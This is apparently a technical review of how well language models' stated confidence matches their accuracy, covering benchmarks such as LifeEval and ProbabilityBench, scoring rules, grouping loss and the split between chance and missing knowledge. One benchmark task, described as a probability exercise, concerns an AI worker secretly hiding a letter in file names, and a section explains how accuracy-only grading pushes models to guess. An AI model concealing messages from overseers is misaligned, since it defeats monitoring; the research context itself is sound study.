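Michael and colleagues set their analysis plan in advance, then tested stated confidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results therefore describe earlier generations of models. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether a given answer was false, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

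These question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which changes the difficulty and keeps the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability:

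P(guess is within r years) = the sum of S(i) · q(i) over all ages i from guess − r to guess + r,

where S(i) is the probability of living to age i, given the person's sex and the age already reached, and q(i) is the probability that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. This gives every answer an exact chance of being right, without the noise of single outcomes.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the actual probability rose by 82. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. It occurs whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, so a model's measured overconfidence depends heavily on how many hard questions the test contains.

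The five models that their developers market as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

Better guesses do not explain this difference. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, and 10 of the 11 models were right 53% to 55% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku was right 53.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8%, but Haiku's average confidence was 79.8% and Gemini's was 53.4%.

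LifeEval may be unusually favourable to reasoning models. Its prompts state the margin, which indicates how hard each question is, whereas trivia questions don't indicate their difficulty. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on a standard and a hard set of tasks, and also found much more overconfidence on the hard set. On the standard set, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, though one model, Claude, was slightly underconfident. On the hard set, all 12 were overconfident, by 20 to 63 points.

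Calibration also depends on what the model is asked to assess. Asking the models to assess effort instead of confidence on the standard tasks reduced the GPT model's overestimate of its success from 11 points to under 2, but increased Claude's underestimate from about 3 points to 17, so no single question works best for every model.

Stated percentages are also coarse. In the LifeEval answers, 91% of the chat models' confidences were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Rounding hardly affects calibration, but it creates many ties, which make it harder to rank answers by how likely they are to be right.

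A model can state a whole distribution for a numerical estimate. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six frontier models of the time to estimate quantities from real-world data and to give each estimate as a prior that further data could update. The priors were about as informative as five samples from the underlying data, whose average has a standard error of 0.45 times the standard deviation of a single value. Posteriors calculated from these priors also tended to be more accurate than those from a naive prior. The models' background knowledge was therefore useful, but a study with 50 samples would outweigh it.

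### Stated confidence in words

Models express confidence in conversation with phrases such as "probably" or "I think", but readers may understand these phrases differently from how models use them. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) therefore tested whether models at least use such phrases consistently.

The researchers asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They averaged these shares over all sentences containing a given phrase and took the result as the confidence that phrase expresses. This method compares a model's words with the consistency of its answers, without checking whether the answers are correct.

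Within one dataset, these averages predicted the confidence behind new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different dataset, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points.

Most models kept the phrases in a similar order of confidence from one dataset to the next. Much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a separate phrase. Without them, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Someone who has learned what percentage "probably" stands for in a model's answers to trivia questions can't safely apply it to the model's answers about medicine.

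### Probes and separate estimators

A probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a language model, as it processes an answer, to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong. A separate estimator uses a second language model to estimate the same probability from the question and answer. Both are trained on a particular kind of question, so their probabilities may be wrong for other kinds.

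In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on a small model they had trained to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. On new questions of this type, their best separate estimator had an ECE of 0.07 and the probe 0.10. On six other datasets, their ECEs rose to 0.24 and 0.38. The separate estimator also took a lot of computation, because it required training and running a second model of the same size.

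The probe had low calibration error on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was only 0.55, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The same model's token probabilities were worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but they separated the answers better. Their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of all the methods in the comparison.

It is hard to separate correct answers from errors well with any confidence signal. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed earlier results on realistic factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

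To show what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. This share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, far above the values in their review.

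### What post-training does to calibration

Before releasing a model, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer, and solve harder problems. This post-training often harms calibration, an effect that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented in 2023.

The kind of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Unlike training on preferences, training on examples still minimises the log score. Across their wider set of models, post-trained versions were often miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

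Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model's confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani and colleagues changed this by asking the model for a confidence c along with each answer and subtracting the Brier score:

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected reward is

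q − (c − q)² − q · (1 − q) = q² − (c − q)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence c equals q, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then q², which grows with q, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work in the same way. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn a higher reward of 0. Damani and colleagues proved that a bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for being right is large enough.

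They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model from 2024, with 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In the results below, the model states its confidence as a number, and the last three columns are averages over six datasets it did not train on.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
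|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibrated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model that learned only from right answers had an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50. Reporting 100% confidence in every answer would give the same results. The model's ECE was lower than the base model's only because it was right more often. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

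Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, the new reward roughly halved the usual reward's calibration error, but the remaining average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Rewarding calibrated confidence therefore works well for the kind of question used in training and only partly for others, at least in a model of this size.

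Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. They make no claim about stated confidence, so the base model's ECE of 0.53 does not contradict their finding. The two experiments also used different questions, and Damani and colleagues let the model reason before answering. Despite these differences, the contrast shows why a claim that a model is calibrated should name the confidence signal.

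Commercial reasoning models did well on LifeEval, which shows that a model can go through this kind of training and still state sensible confidences. But Michael and colleagues compared finished products, so their study can't show which part of the training helped.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on how benchmarks grade answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise the argument, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, an answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance whenever q is above zero. Developers who train and select models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

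Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing confident mistakes more than admissions of ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with probability q of being right then scores q − k · (1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when q is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should therefore guess only when its confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only above 75%.

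A penalty for wrong answers changes when answering is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising its own mistakes. If right and wrong answers often have the same confidence, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a strict penalty will suppress many right answers. Yona and colleagues would rather have models give doubtful answers and express the doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest publishing a calibration score next to every accuracy score, which would work with either approach.

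Developers rarely publish calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. The evidence on recent models therefore comes mainly from outside researchers.

### Testing recent models against exact probabilities

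*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on invented cases in which the exact probability of each outcome can be calculated. The models had to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, whether a company would default on its debt, and whether an AI worker had hidden a secret letter in a file name. For each case, a program generated all the relevant facts, then wrote a memo that revealed only some of them. The exact probability of an outcome is the total probability of the sets of facts that fit the memo and lead to that outcome, divided by the total probability of all sets that fit the memo.

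The file names show how this works. Each contains 16 random letters. In half of the cases, the worker replaces the letter at a certain position with the secret one. Suppose the memo reveals that the secret letter is a, b, c or d, and the letter at that position is b. If the worker hid the secret letter, the chance of seeing b there is 1 in 4. If not, it is 1 in 26. The two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the worker hid the letter is

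(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/26) = 26/30, or about 87%.

Dai and colleagues scored each model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse its expected log score is than that of the exact probabilities. A perfect score is 0. One sample memo describes a paper with an 86% chance of acceptance. A model that answers 50% gets a divergence of 0.29 on this memo, and one that answers 99% gets 0.25, so overconfidence in the more likely outcome can score almost as badly as favoring neither outcome.

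Each model received 25 earlier memos with their outcomes before judging new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest for the other two tasks. Eight of the 16 models were decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing an answer. They were often the best choice for a given budget. In 14 cases, no other model was both cheaper and more accurate on the same task, and 10 of those cases were decision models.

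More examples did not always help. Dai and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 50 for two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and a decision model called Jev. In peer review, Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203, while Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. The benchmark's figures imply that always forecasting 24%, the overall acceptance rate, would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna did with 50 examples. However, the effect of examples on Luna varied considerably between tasks and repetitions, and both models improved in credit risk.

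The exact probabilities are those that someone who knew the program's rules would give, but the models had to work out the rules from a few dozen examples, which many different rules can fit. In the version of the peer-review task that hides the most information, 50 examples are expected to cover less than 4% of the possible cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. So even an ideal reasoner would usually miss the exact probabilities. A high divergence can mean that a model used the examples badly, or that the examples fit too many different rules.

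## How a calibrated model can hide ambiguity

Dai and colleagues could compare forecasts with exact probabilities because a program had generated every case. Most evaluators have only the outcomes, and an outcome shows the true function's output at one input. It gives no information about the other functions that fitted the same observations.

In the four-rule problem, a model is given f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 and predicts f(2) = 2 with 99% confidence. If the true rule is f(x) = x, the model has no realised error. It would also have none if f(x) = x were the only rule in the reference family, but then the data would determine the answer and justify the confidence. Any score calculated only from the confidence and the outcome is the same in both cases, which is why Lei and Cooper call realised error insufficient when several functions fit.

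### Many questions about one function

Asking about more inputs of the same function does not solve the problem. Suppose a model is asked whether f(x) is greater than x for each whole number from 2 to 101. The answer is always yes if the rule is x² or x³, and always no if it is x or x mod 2. If the four rules are equally likely, the probability of "yes" is 50% for each input. But only one rule is true, so the hundred answers are either all yes or all no. A model that reports 50% throughout has a calibration error of 50 percentage points in both cases. A model that reports 100% confidence in the same answer throughout has an error of zero if that answer is correct and 100 points if it is wrong.

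*Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) shows that a forecaster with the right model can still look miscalibrated, however much data is collected. Suppose an unknown average comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds independent noise, also with variance 1. Before any measurements, the correct forecast for each one is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, which gives a 50% chance of a value below 0. If the unknown average happens to be 0.5, about 31% of the measurements will fall below 0, and taking more of them will not bring that share closer to 50%. Conversely, if every measurement came independently from the curve with variance 2, the same forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, even though the model's assumption that the measurements share an unknown average would be wrong.

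Gopal proposes comparing a model's calibration error with the error expected if the model's own distribution were correct. To estimate the expected error, the evaluator draws one function from that distribution, simulates outcomes from it, calculates the calibration error, and repeats this many times. In the yes-or-no example, the honest model's expected error is exactly 50 points, so observing that error is no evidence against it. The certain model's expected error is zero, so an error of 100 points would refute it.

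The difficulty is that the answers depend on each other. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems showing that a forecaster who does not learn the outcome after each forecast expects to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the forecaster regards them as independent. This condition does not apply when the forecaster gets feedback. A forecaster who learns the answer at x = 2 can rule out two of the four rules and answer the other 99 questions with certainty.

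### Cases with equal confidence

An evaluator can also test a model on many different functions. The outcomes are then closer to independent, but calibration averages over cases that may have little in common.

Suppose the data allow only one answer to half of the questions, and two equally likely answers to the other half. One model assigns 75% confidence to every answer. It gets all of the first half right and half of the second, so it is right 75% of the time and its expected calibration error is zero. Another model assigns 100% confidence on the first half and 50% on the second, and its error is also zero. Only the second model's confidence shows which questions are ambiguous.

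The Brier score does separate the two models. The first scores 0.75 · 0.25² + 0.25 · 0.75² = 0.1875, and the second scores 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.125. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, use a decomposition that gives the difference a name:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is the same as reliability in the earlier decomposition. Irreducible loss is what a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would still lose. Grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Write q for an answer's true chance of being right, and a for the average of q over all answers with the same confidence. Then

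grouping loss = the average over all answers of (q − a)².

For the model that always reports 75%, q is 1 or 0.5 and a is 0.75, so every answer contributes 0.25² = 0.0625.

| Confidence | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 100% on settled questions, 50% on ambiguous ones | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

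In a medical example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the cancer rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other. Recalibration, which corrects the confidence values, can't separate these patients because they all have the same score.

Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration loss because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take the answers at one confidence level, use a decision tree to divide them into groups with different accuracies, and measure how much these accuracies differ on fresh data. They also correct for sampling noise and for the effect of binning, both of which would inflate the estimate. The method cannot detect differences within the groups, so a low estimate does not prove that the grouping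 loss is low.

In a test of 15 image classifiers, most had substantial grouping loss on pictures in unusual styles, such as paintings, toys and origami, and recalibration did not reduce it. They had little or none on ordinary photographs. Similarly, a text classifier trained on five topics had grouping loss on five new topics but showed no sign of it on the familiar ones. A model has the least evidence about unfamiliar inputs, so calibration may hide the most ambiguity where users most need to know how uncertain the model is.

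Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a similar problem in early open language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by the consistency of its answers. Its overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal, but calibration was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss was only 0.002, compared with a calibration loss of 0.013, so the average grouping loss can be small even when the model is badly miscalibrated for particular groups.

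A model can even ignore its observations and remain calibrated. If we add the rule 2x to the four rules and draw the true rule at random from the five, a model that always gives each rule a probability of one fifth will be right about each of them a fifth of the time. It gives 2x that probability even after observing f(1) = 1, which rules 2x out. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) reports this failure in tests of statistical software. A supposed posterior that was just the prior passed every check that did not involve the data, but checks that combined the data with the unknown quantities exposed it after a handful of simulations.

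As a remedy, Chen and colleagues calibrated each group separately, which improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss. Multicalibration extends this idea by requiring calibration in many overlapping groups at once. But Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that multicalibration needs an impractical amount of data in common situations, such as classification with a fairly large number of labels.

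Conformal prediction produces sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability, averaged over inputs. Coverage can be higher than this for some kinds of input and lower for others, though users sometimes read the probability as a guarantee for the case in front of them. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution of the data, such as a reference family with prior weights.

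### The mix of tasks

Calibration also depends on which functions the evaluator includes. Suppose a model receives the two observations above and always chooses the straight line with 99% confidence. If the true rule is a straight line in 99% of the tasks, the model is perfectly calibrated. If the four rules are equally common, it is right 25% of the time and overconfident by 74 percentage points. The model's observations, answer and confidence are the same in both tests.

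Benchmark designers may make a model look well calibrated without intending to. Simple, familiar functions are easy to think of, and a model that favours them will do well on a test full of them. The test then shows that the model's assumptions match the designers' choices, but an engineer working with an unusual material can't rely on that match.

Matta and colleagues use an extreme example to show that a calibrated model can be miscalibrated on part of a test. If we keep only the questions that any calibrated model answered wrongly, its accuracy on them is zero, so it is miscalibrated at every confidence level above zero. This is too harsh as a criticism, because even a perfect forecaster of chance events would fail if judged only on the forecasts it got wrong. A fairer test selects questions by features known before the answers are, such as topic or the number of functions that fit the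 data.

Matta and colleagues also describe two kinds of incoherent confidence that can pass a calibration test. In one, a model is highly confident in answers that exclude each other. It might give its chosen answers 80% confidence and be right 80% of the time, yet also give 80% to a rival answer when asked about it. An evaluator who grades only the chosen answers will miss this. In the other, a model is more confident about a hard question than about an easier question that has to be answered along the way. For instance, saying where a film's director was born requires knowing who the director is and where that person was born. If the question names the director, there is one less thing to know, so confidence should not fall.

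In one test, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters stated its confidence in different answers to the same question. The total differed from 100% by an average of about 500 percentage points, because the model was nearly certain of several answers in turn. A second test used two-step questions and measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples. Confidence fell in 31% of cases after the model was given the answer to the first step. Some of these falls could be noise, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate.

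Neither signal was well calibrated in these tests, with an RMS calibration error of 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.25 for agreement. The results therefore show incoherence alongside miscalibration, and only the constructed examples show that a calibrated model can be incoherent. Matta and colleagues suggest that calibration and coherence are independent, but the two improved together in another of their experiments. When they asked a small Llama model to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22%, and its confidence in two-step questions came 41% closer to the product of its confidences in the steps.

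### What a Bayesian forecaster expects

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule should not have these problems, at least by its own reckoning. Dawid proved this for someone who forecasts rain every day and learns each result before making the next forecast. An evaluator selects days for a test by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. The rule might select every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a rainy one. Write

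π = the average forecast on the selected days,

p = the share of the selected days on which it rained.

The forecaster assigns probability 1 to p − π shrinking to zero as the number of selected days grows without limit.

The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. On each selected day, given everything known beforehand, the forecaster expects the difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average. Dawid divides each difference by the number of days selected so far and keeps a running total of the results. The expected square of this total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41, where π is now the circle constant. The running total of a fair game with such a bound must settle at a finite value, which it can do only if the average difference goes to zero.

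Being able to choose the days makes this much stronger than ordinary calibration. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days that follow a rainy one. A forecaster who wrongly treats the days as independent, and starts with no preference for any frequency of rain, gives a probability of (r + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. These forecasts settle at 50%, so they pass the ordinary test but fail on the days after rain, when it rains 80% of the time. *On Individual Risk* (2014) therefore treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check" and introduces a series of stricter tests.

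The same method can detect miscalibration in the model that reports 75% throughout. The model is right on only half of the ambiguous questions, so its confidence is too high on a test that selects those questions in advance. But the evaluator has to know which questions are ambiguous, and can't identify them from the model's confidence because it is the same for every question.

The main objection to Dawid's theorem is that the forecaster's own probabilities may be badly wrong. In a comment on the paper, Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. These beliefs obey the laws of probability, and the person fully expects to be calibrated, but ordinary weather will soon prove the beliefs wrong. A model whose prior gives the straight line a weight of 99% is in the same position, since under its own prior it would be right 99% of the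 time.

Dawid found the result troubling too, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a reasonable person should allow for that. A Bayesian who notices poor calibration can't just correct the next forecasts, because those forecasts already take the whole record into account. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system and revise or replace them when they conflict with experience, even though this breaks the rules of Bayesian updating.

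He also wondered whether any prior could be calibrated whatever happens. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. The proof uses a case in which the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. Among the days with a forecast of 30%, for instance, the share of rainy days will approach some other number.

*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) proves that any given forecaster fails to be calibrated on nearly all weather sequences, in a topological sense of "nearly all". The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding a stretch of weather. One player makes it snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. By continuing for long enough, this player can create a large gap between forecasts and outcomes, whatever the other player did before. Belot argues that it is odd to require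 a rational forecaster to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

Dawid replied to an earlier version of this objection that any Bayesian with computable forecasts gives such sequences a total probability of zero. Belot's result shows that a set can have probability zero and still be topologically typical. The objection has less force for the functions discussed here, because an unknown function usually does not change in response to the forecast, and a wrong prior is the more realistic danger.

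### What a proper score rewards

Proper scores give defenders of outcome-based evaluation a better argument than Dawid's theorem does. Like calibration error, a proper score compares forecasts with outcomes, but it also rewards a model whose forecasts reflect ambiguity, provided that the evaluator averages the score over enough tasks.

To see why, keep the data and the input fixed. Write p(y) for the posterior predictive probability of the value y, and q(y) for the probability that the model gives it. If the true function is a random draw from the posterior, the value y occurs with probability p(y) and costs the model −ln q(y). The expected log score is therefore

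−(the sum over y of p(y) · ln q(y)).

Adding and subtracting the sum of p(y) · ln p(y) splits this into two parts:

expected log score = −(the sum of p(y) · ln p(y)) + (the sum of p(y) · ln(p(y) ÷ q(y))).

The first part is the entropy of the posterior predictive, which measures how widely it spreads its probability and doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the model gives the same forecast.

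With the four rules at x = 2, the posterior predictive gives 0, 2, 4 and 8 a probability of one quarter each. Its entropy is ln 4 = 1.39, which is the best possible expected score. Now suppose a model gives 99% to the value 2 and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other three. Its expected score is

−0.25 · ln(0.99) − 0.75 · ln(0.01 ÷ 3) = 4.28.

Overconfidence raises the average loss by 2.89. If the true rule is x, the confident model's loss is 0.01, which is lower than the other model's. In the other three quarters of cases, its loss is 5.70, which is much higher than the other model's.

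Müller, Hollmann and colleagues used the same result to train neural networks in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). They repeatedly drew a function from a chosen prior, generated a small dataset from it, hid one value, and trained the network to predict that value under the log score. Each dataset came from a single function, and they never gave the network a list of the alternatives. Even so, the posterior predictive for each dataset minimizes the average score, as long as the network is flexible enough to represent it. When they drew the functions from a Gaussian process, the trained network's predicted means and intervals were almost identical to those of the exact posterior predictive.

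Outcomes across many tasks contain information about the other functions that fit the data, although a single outcome does not. Those functions are the true function in other tasks with similar data, and a model that ignores them predicts worse on those tasks.

A network can still miss the best possible score. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can calculate the mean and variance of a Gaussian process forecast through repeated small corrections, one per layer. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. On Sacramento house prices, a trained network closely matched a standard Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby sales, where the data constrain the forecast least. Networks also had trouble with datasets larger than those in training,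 and they failed outright without a suitable normalisation of their attention layers. Kang and colleagues trained these networks on artificial data from a known prior, but nobody knows the mix of functions in a language model's training text.

The argument from proper scores also depends on the mix of tasks in the evaluation. The score rewards the posterior predictive under the evaluator's distribution of functions. If 99% of the true rules are straight lines and the other three share the remaining 1%, the confident forecast is the posterior predictive, with an expected score of 0.07. The forecast that gives each rule one quarter still scores 1.39. A proper score can therefore reward near-certainty that comes entirely from the prior. Whether this is desirable depends on how well the test represents the tasks the model will be used for.

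The average also has to cover many separate functions. Extreme overconfidence shows up quickly. After two independent tasks, the 99% model beats the model that gives each value 25% only if it is right both times, a 1 in 16 chance. Milder errors take longer to detect. A model that gives 40% to the value 2 and 20% to each of the others has an expected score of 1.44, barely worse than 1.39, and the expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 150 tasks. Hundreds of inputs from a single function would not replace those tasks, for the same reason as in the yes-or-no example. A laboratory that studies one new material has only one function, so it has to trust that results from other tasks carry over.

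Even with a representative test and plenty of tasks, an average score does not show how much of the loss was avoidable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have the best possible probabilities or very poor ones. Similarly, a log score of 1.39 is ideal when four equally likely values remain, but poor when the data determine the answer, because the best possible score is then zero. The criticism of calibration error therefore applies partly to proper scores too. Proper scores favour honest forecasts on average, but to judge the confidence of one forecast from one set of observations, an evaluator needs to know which functions still fit and how much weight each deserves.

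## Telling chance from missing knowledge

You can't tell from a probability alone, even a correct one, why an outcome is uncertain. If the four rules from the first section are equally likely, f(2) has a 50% chance of being greater than 2, and a fair coin has the same chance of landing heads. But a single measurement of f(2) would show whether it is greater than 2, while no number of past tosses helps to predict the next one.

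Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, or from a question having several valid answers, and it would remain even if we knew the true process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could remove it. The uncertainty about the coin is entirely aleatoric, and the uncertainty about f(2) is entirely epistemic. A laboratory choosing its next experiment needs to know which kind it faces, because taking more measurements would waste money if only aleatoric uncertainty remained.

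A range of probabilities can express the difference between chance and missing knowledge. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt language models for a lower and an upper probability for each answer, and approximate the missing knowledge as 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. For a coin known to be fair, both lower probabilities are 0.5, so the result is 0. If each side could have any probability from 0 to 1, both lower probabilities are 0, so the result is 1. When Yang and colleagues asked for a single confidence instead, the stated uncertainty stayed high and flat as they added examples to the prompt, even though the models' errors fell.

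### Splitting the variance and the entropy

Suppose that each function f in the reference family gives "yes" a probability p_f. Write m for the average of p_f, weighted by how plausible the data leave each function. If we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the law of total variance gives

m · (1 − m) = the average of p_f · (1 − p_f) + the variance of p_f.

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. The average on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain if we knew the function. The variance of p_f is the epistemic part, and *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as this variance. For a numerical outcome, the total variance is likewise the average of the variances under each function plus the variance of the functions' means. The four rules have no noise, so their variance of 8.75 at x = 2 is all epistemic.

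Entropy splits in a similar way:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of each function's forecast + mutual information.

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, which is how much we can expect to learn about the function by observing the outcome.

All the situations in the table have a 50% chance of "yes".

| Situation | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic entropy |
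|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, but we don't know which | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Two noiseless functions that give opposite answers | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |

The two splits agree on the pure cases but not on the biased coin, where 36% of the variance but only 28% of the entropy is epistemic. They can differ far more for numerical predictions, because entropy ignores the distance between them. Four equally likely rules that predict 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 have the same entropy as four that predict 0, 2, 4 and 8. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 0.1 would have no reason to investigate the first four rules further, and their variance is correspondingly small.

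### Why single outcomes cannot teach the split

Both splits require weighting the functions, or at least the probabilities they give. Some researchers have therefore trained models to report a distribution over probabilities, called a second-order distribution. It would put all its weight on 50% for the fair coin, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the two opposite functions.

The training data contain only outcomes, and "yes" occurs half the time in both situations. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss in both, whatever loss function the developer chooses. A strictly proper score would have to give the honest report a lower expected loss than any other report in each situation, which is impossible when each report's expected loss is the same in both. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise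 conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper score for second-order reports. The Brier score of the average probability still rewards the right average, but it does not depend on the spread.

In practice, the losses that researchers use can reward a wrong spread. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analysed methods that average an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. With the squared error of a probability p, an outcome y and an average report m, this gives

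average of (p − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of p.

Any spread in the report increases the loss, so the model minimizes its loss by reporting none. After a single toss that lands heads, this means reporting complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

Other methods add a penalty for reports that are far from uniform. In coin-toss simulations by Bengs and colleagues, the reported uncertainty depended largely on the weight of this penalty, which the developer chooses. They measured the spread of the best report on a scale from 0, for complete certainty, to 9.97, for a uniform distribution. After 10 tosses, the spread was 0 with a weight of 0.00001 and 9.96 with a weight of 10. With the larger weight, it was still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses, although the data had by then determined the probability almost exactly.

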